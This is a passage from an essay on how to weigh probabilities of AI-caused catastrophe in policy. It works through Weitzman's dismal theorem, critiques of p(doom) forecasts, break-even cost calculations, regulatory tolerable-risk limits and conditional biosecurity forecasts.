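| 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 | 0.2% | 20 |
| 100,000 | 0.0025% | 2.5 | 0.04% | 40 |
| 1 million | 0.000125% | 1.25 | 0.008% | 80 |

The expected deaths halve at each step with the probabilities on the left, and their total approaches 20 as the table gets longer. With the probabilities on the right, the expected deaths double at each step, so the total grows without limit. If the table continued to 10 billion deaths, slightly more than the number of people alive, the last disaster would have a probability of only about 1 in 8 million but would account for half of all the expected deaths.

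In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that something like the right-hand case is hard to avoid when people are learning about a poorly understood danger. He called this result the dismal theorem. It concerns consumption (roughly, what people have to live on) after any damage from climate change. In standard economic models, the poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. At the level of risk aversion Weitzman considered plausible, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and the value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

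Suppose the growth of consumption follows a bell curve. If the curve's spread is known, the amount society should pay now for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is finite, because a bell curve makes extreme collapses so rare. But in practice people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be larger than they think. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a curve with fatter tails. As collapses get more severe, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of an extra unit rises, so the amount society should pay has no upper limit for any finite number of observations.

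Weitzman used 22 published studies, plus an allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from thawing soils, to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide gave a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He admitted that these were extremely crude guesses. But he argued that the tail of extreme outcomes matters more when we know less about it, so we shouldn't ignore such guesses as unscientific.

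Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the answer finite. Weitzman did this by putting a value on avoiding death. The minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if a life is worth 100 times a person's yearly consumption, and 0.1% if it is worth 1,000 times. The answer still depends heavily on which value the economist picks, and nobody knows the right value for a whole civilisation.

Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem depends on very special assumptions. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. If everyone dying counts as losing a hundred years of world output, roughly in line with Weitzman's lower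 figure for a life, spending the $10 trillion is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, society should pay at most about $1 million.

Nordhaus also thought that the tails were too thin for the theorem to apply. Ice-core records suggested that doubling carbon dioxide couldn't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found that very deep ones were rare enough to keep the expected loss finite, unless people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed. Weitzman had anticipated the point about temperature, arguing that even if physics limits the warming, the damage it would do is so uncertain that the losses remain practically unlimited. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach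 than to its particulars.

Nordhaus's most useful objection for AI is that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies, however much they add to the expected loss. He also distinguishes the theorem from a milder case in which extreme events affect the answer a lot, but the answer eventually settles. For example, a town deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance grows at first and then levels off, rare earthquakes matter but the town can still choose a distance, whereas under the dismal theorem the distance would keep growing.

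The milder situation seems common. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) finds that around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, which the UN's climate panel would call "extremely unlikely". He points out that most of the dangers people insure against, such as car crashes, are also extremely unlikely by that definition.

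### Whether AI risk is a mugging

Nordhaus ended his reply with other possible tail events, including asteroids and "robotic enslavement". Whether the fear of AI is a case of Pascal's mugging depends on the probability and on whose decision it is, but the label is often misleading. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people have started to use it for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. A 5% risk is 500 trillion times as likely as the magic in Bostrom's dialogue, and no seriously proposed cut-off for ignoring small probabilities would exclude it.

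The dismal theorem in its strict form doesn't apply either if we count only the people now alive, since AI can't kill more than all of them. The loss is open-ended only if we also count future generations. Among people now alive, the expected number of deaths is finite, but much of it can still come from the most extreme outcome, as in the table of disasters above.

The next table uses four estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, either by 2100 or with no date given. The first two are the medians for AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the third is LeCun's upper limit, and the last is the median from the survey that asked college graduates for odds. The table shows what one person might achieve if 10,000 people working on the problem could together remove a tenth of the risk and the benefit were divided equally among them.

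| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people now alive | One worker's share of the lives saved | The same share, counting only 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 250 million | 2,500 | 30 million |
| 0.38% | 32 million | 320 | 3.8 million |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 8 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 30 million | 280 | 0.003 | 33 |

For a government, the first three rows are ordinary risk management. An American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year is also around 0.01%, and nobody considers seat belts a case of Pascal's mugging. Even at 0.01%, the expected deaths among people now alive would justify a lot of spending, provided the spending reduced the risk. At 1 in 30 million, the case for doing much about AI depends almost entirely on future generations, and a sceptic can fairly object that the conclusion rests entirely on how many future people are assumed.

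An individual's position looks more like Pascal's. At a 3% risk, each worker in the table has about a 1 in 3 million chance of preventing extinction. At 0.01%, the chance is one in a billion, and the expected eight lives saved are about as many as a steady donor to a good malaria charity might hope to save. Balfour (2021) builds a new mugging from such small chances in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. The mugger wants Pascal to buy him a pint in a pub. He claims no magic powers and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and tiny but realistic chances that an everyday action could affect it.

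The usual reply is that people routinely act on tiny chances of making a difference. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on large risks to voting. If one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make 300 million people $100 better off each, the vote is worth $3,000 in expectation. If each voter ignored chances that small, everyone would stay at home. Similarly, if each of the 10,000 workers ignored any effect smaller than one in a million, all of them would quit, and together they would give up the chance to remove a tenth of the risk.

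That is a convincing argument against judging each person's tiny contribution separately. The comparison with voting is weaker in another respect, because a vote for a candidate can only help that candidate, whereas work on AI safety might make things worse, for example by making powerful systems easier to sell. If a researcher has a 1 in 3 million chance of preventing extinction and a chance nine-tenths as large of causing it, the net benefit is a tenth of what it would be without the risk of harm. If the chance of causing extinction is 12% higher than the researcher thought, the work does more harm than good. Multiplying by 100 trillion future lives makes the expected benefit or harm much larger, but doesn't help determine whether the work is beneficial or harmful.

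Someone who trusts the estimates of 1% to 10% can therefore conclude that society should take the risk seriously without resolving the paradoxes, since the people now alive are reason enough. Someone who trusts 0.01% can reach the same conclusion if some measures clearly work at a reasonable cost. Below about one in a million, the answer depends on how much future people count and whether very small probabilities deserve any weight. Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma suggests that any answer to the second question will be uncomfortable.

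## Deciding what the estimates can be used for

An expected loss is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has justified a probability of AI catastrophe well enough for governments to rely on it. They object only to governments basing policy on such forecasts, not to academics making them or companies using them.

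### Induction, deduction and judgement

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of a probability by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI.

They reject past cases because no reference class is close enough. But people make useful forecasts without an obvious reference class. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Nobody had settled which earlier wars were the right comparison. However, those forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border and learned the answer within weeks, while nobody forecasting an AI catastrophe has comparable evidence.

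Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate what a theory can do with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. In a real example, astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extend the pattern to large ones. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Even if we knew that amount exactly, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the AI. This part of the argument seems right.

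That leaves judgement, which is hard to check because a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger and still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% sure that the other would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts graded with the logarithmic rule, or a trillion with the Brier rule.

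They conclude that if any estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, though even those may be far too high. Events since 2024 have weakened the case for preferring those estimates. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, which is a reason not to choose the lower numbers automatically.

### Numbers and words

The blogger Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of engineers reporting that a Mars landing by 2050 is "very unlikely". A landing on Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and so is a trip to the Andromeda galaxy. Percentages distinguish these events better than the growing list of phrases the team would otherwise need. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made a similar point at a conference that Harvard Kennedy School (2026)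 describes, saying that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, which protects experts from ever being wrong.

A probability estimate doesn't have to show how much its author knows. Alexander would give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and also for an unknown process with two outcomes arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask the author. He adds that if a good forecasting team gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who uses 17% will do better over many such questions than one who picks a number at random.

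Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that such probabilities make sense in principle, but they object that the ones for AI are bad. The oil trader example doesn't address this objection, because the trader can learn from experience whose numbers to use. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but thinks a probability is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. He adds that someone with no knowledge should say 50%. This is doubtful because, as with Laplace's rule, the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided up.

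Listeners also have to understand the number. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think a techno-optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. That may well happen, but only the 15% figure revealed that Khan and her critics meant such different things by "optimist".

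### Justifying costly measures to the public

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about democracy. They hold that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. If it bans companies from publishing their AI models for anyone to use, it owes the people who would have benefited an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 3% isn't an adequate one. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it.

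A reader replied that uncertainty can be used to argue for either side. The essay also asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but someone who thinks the risk can't be estimated has little basis for saying that. The burden of proof is another difficulty, because companies building advanced AI may be endangering people who never agreed to it, and those people could reasonably reject the belief that the AI is safe. Still, the democratic principle shows that a government needs reasons it can explain, and that a survey median isn't enough.

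A decision usually implies a limit on the probability of a danger rather than a precise figure. A government that turns down a safety measure is acting as if the risk were below some level, given what it believes about the measure's cost and benefits. Defenders of forecasting often go further and say that every decision implies a probability, so refusing to give a number doesn't avoid having one. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* offers an alternative to assigning probabilities, which is to propose several options, criticise them as hard as the decision deserves, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. Committees work roughly like this. But critics of an expensive safety law will soon ask how likely the danger is, and any answer will at least rule out some probabilities.

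### Two criticisms from autumn 2026

The Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht thinks numbers can make a fear look more scientific than it is, an effect he calls "illusory objectivity". In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares AI forecasts with earlier population scares. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and a computer simulation called World3 then gave similar fears charts and numbers. Recht cites Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that when experts turn a political question into a technical one, they exclude the people the decision will affect. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz, who thinks more science often gives both sides of a political dispute more to argue about.

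This is a good objection to using a computed forecast to settle a debate. It applies less well to most p(doom) figures, which come from surveys and interviews, because many of the people who give these figures admit that they are guessing. Ehrlich's mistake is also only weak evidence about AI.

Recht further argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they want to build. If so, the forecasts of progress could come true partly because companies are spending enormous sums to make them come true. The forecasts would be no less accurate for that, but governments could change the outcome by changing what companies are allowed or paid to do. Earlier in November, Recht (2026) wrote in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* that predicting something well doesn't prove that the forecaster understands it.

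In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) writes that people use forecasts to make conversation, get attention and build a reputation, as well as to make decisions. He thinks even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. For example, strategists at a large maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The company needed to know whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, but the strategists gave little thought to this.

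A p(doom) has the same limitation. Even if a government knew that the risk was exactly 5%, it wouldn't know whether to guard laboratories, power grids or AI companies' own computers. Despite Harford's example, the size of the risk matters, because a government also has to decide how much to spend.

### Finding the break-even probability

Suppose a government is considering a package of outside testing, better security and constant monitoring for the most advanced AI. It would cost $100 billion in total between now and 2050, and would remove a twentieth of whatever risk of AI-caused catastrophe there is by then. The package is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost, so

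break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

The loss is at least 800 million deaths. For its dashboard of AI forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate the loss is about $1,760 trillion, roughly 15 years of world output. A twentieth of that loss is $88 trillion, and dividing $100 billion by this amount gives a break-even probability of about 0.11%.

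The expert panel's medians for 2050 are 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, both well above 0.11%. People at either end of that range should therefore support the package, without needing to settle who is right. The next table changes only the cost.

| Total cost | Break-even probability | Worthwhile at 1%? | Worthwhile at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.011% | Yes | Yes |
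| $100 billion | 0.11% | Yes | Yes |
| $3 trillion | 3.4% | No | Yes |
| $50 trillion | 57% | No | No |

The difference between 1% and 5% matters only in the third row, where the measure might be a delay that postponed some of AI's benefits. In the last row, even someone who puts the risk at 5% should look for a cheaper measure, at least if they count only people now alive. LeCun's 0.01% is just below the break-even point in the first row, so his disagreement with the panel affects the decisions in the first two rows.

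The other inputs are guesses too. If the package removed only a two-hundredth of the risk, its break-even probability would be 1.1%, which is between the panel's two figures. Valuing each life at $220,000 instead of $2.2 million would have the same effect. If the package increased the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, no probability of catastrophe would justify it, and a higher probability would mean that it did more expected harm. People who disagree about such a measure may therefore do better to argue about whether it works than about how probable a catastrophe is.

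The estimate also has to be the probability of a catastrophe without the package. One of their readers pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a collision would be about zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needs to deflect asteroids. Likewise, if a forecaster gives 1% because they expect strict testing, their estimate is not a reason to cancel the tests. The mistake is easier to make with AI because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them, so it's hard to say what "no precautions" would mean.

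### Policies that don't depend on the number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a plausible example, since it would help stop someone trying to make a pathogen without AI. Protecting AI companies from hackers would also be useful if AI never threatened anyone's life.

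*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five ways AI could develop, including one in which progress levels off. A government could test a policy against each of them without giving any a probability. In *Beyond the Forecast*, Recht (2026) also prefers imagining what might happen and planning a response. He points out that nobody can predict when or where an earthquake will happen, but knowing roughly how often they occur helps governments write building rules. Nobody knows even roughly how often AI catastrophes would occur. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke on the same panel as Tetlock, measures success in disasters by how much harm people avoid. By her measure, preparation worked if 4,000 people die instead of 100,000, whether or not anyone foresaw the disaster.

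These are sensible places to start, but requiring a policy to be worthwhile even at negligible risk gives the risk no weight. Fire insurance would fail that requirement. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers asked whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. If the risk is 20%, measures that everyone finds painless may be far too little.

### Tolerable risks

For other hazards, regulators often set limits in advance. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for nearly all workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

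Between those levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, mentions a suggestion that the cost could be up to ten times the benefit before it counts as grossly disproportionate. The guidance gives the value of preventing a death as about £1.65 million in 2008. Above the upper limit, companies must act almost regardless of cost.

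An average person's chance of dying in an AI-caused catastrophe is at least a tenth of the chance that one happens. The panel's forecasts up to 2030 imply a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 50,000 if progress is slow and 1 in 4,500 if it is rapid. The limit for the public is between these two figures, so the dispute does matter here. But even the lower risk is about twenty times the broadly acceptable level, so HSE's standards would require precautions in either case. With a factor of ten, the $100 billion package would break even at 0.011% instead of 0.11%.

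HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It says a single major industrial site should pose at most a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of killing 50 or more. If the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, as HSE assumed for chemical sites, the limit for 800 million deaths would be about 1 in 80 billion a year. The risk from AI would then be intolerable on every estimate discussed so far, but so would the risk from asteroids, which is about 800 times that limit by Toby Ord's estimate. HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even burst dams or crushes in stadiums, so it is a poor guide to the end of a civilisation.

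How HSE arrived at that limit may be more useful than the limit itself. HSE started from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Experts supplied the estimates, but elected politicians decided how much risk was too much, which partly answers Jasanoff's objection. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* similarly recommends combining technical analysis with finding out what the public is worried about and why.

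In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes having AI models read each AI company's code and research notes and forecast specific disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological incident that kills a million people. If the probability rose above a threshold, regulators would pause development until it fell. The models would first have to show accuracy in forecasting more common events. Abaluck admits that the threshold is hard to set and says only that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly call for immediate action. That figure is about 45 times the yearly risk of catastrophe that the panel expects with rapid progress, so it gives no guidance on the cases people disagree about.

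### Forecasts that compare policies

Abaluck thinks the most useful forecast would give the risk with and without a particular regulation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* comes close to this. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

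| Condition | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. At $220 billion per 100,000 deaths, that reduction is worth about $1.9 billion a year, and more if the epidemic would be larger. A government could compare that figure with the cost of screening DNA orders and making AI models harder to jailbreak. It would also have to count the cost of keeping the models closed, a restriction that Narayanan and Kapoor thought hard to justify. Unlike p(doom), this forecast is about a specific danger and what could be done about it, as Harford wanted.

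Conditional forecasts also remain useful when people misjudge the speed of AI progress. The experts said the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. Policymakers could then switch to the 1.5% estimate.

The specialists and the generalists gave similar answers here. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive says the two groups have so far tended to agree about AI's risks in biology and cybersecurity. They disagree much more about extinction.

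As with mask mandates, these forecasts can still mislead if governments act only once the danger is high. Alexander describes a partial remedy, which is to ask AI forecasters for a separate forecast under each of the 1,024 combinations of ten background facts and see whether the policy still makes a difference when everything else stays the same. At least one company is trying something like this, but nobody has yet studied how well it works.

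### Smaller harms as early signs

If the disputed range includes the break-even point, the remaining option is to narrow the range. One advantage Harford sees in the institute's dashboard is that it also forecasts smaller losses, which people can observe. The AI Incident Database, which Shendruk uses to chart harms from AI, has more than 1,600 cases, including a child hit by a driverless car and an 86-year-old woman whom scammers cheated of nearly $1 million. But the count depends on what people notice and report, and it would rise as more people used AI even if the technology were getting safer.

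Losses from cybercrime are easier to compare with a forecast. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. A figure near $50 billion would be some evidence for rapid progress, and so for the higher risk estimates, but it would be little evidence about whether AI could kill hundreds of millions of people.

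Researchers can also look for better indicators of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers should change people's estimates of that risk. Karger would like to track people's answers to questions about risks and policies for decades, as economists have tracked inflation expectations since the 1960s. A long record would show whether people revised their estimates when the evidence changed.

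Some evidence suggests that this can work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together. They also said they would double their estimates if a later trial found that AI made people five times as successful.
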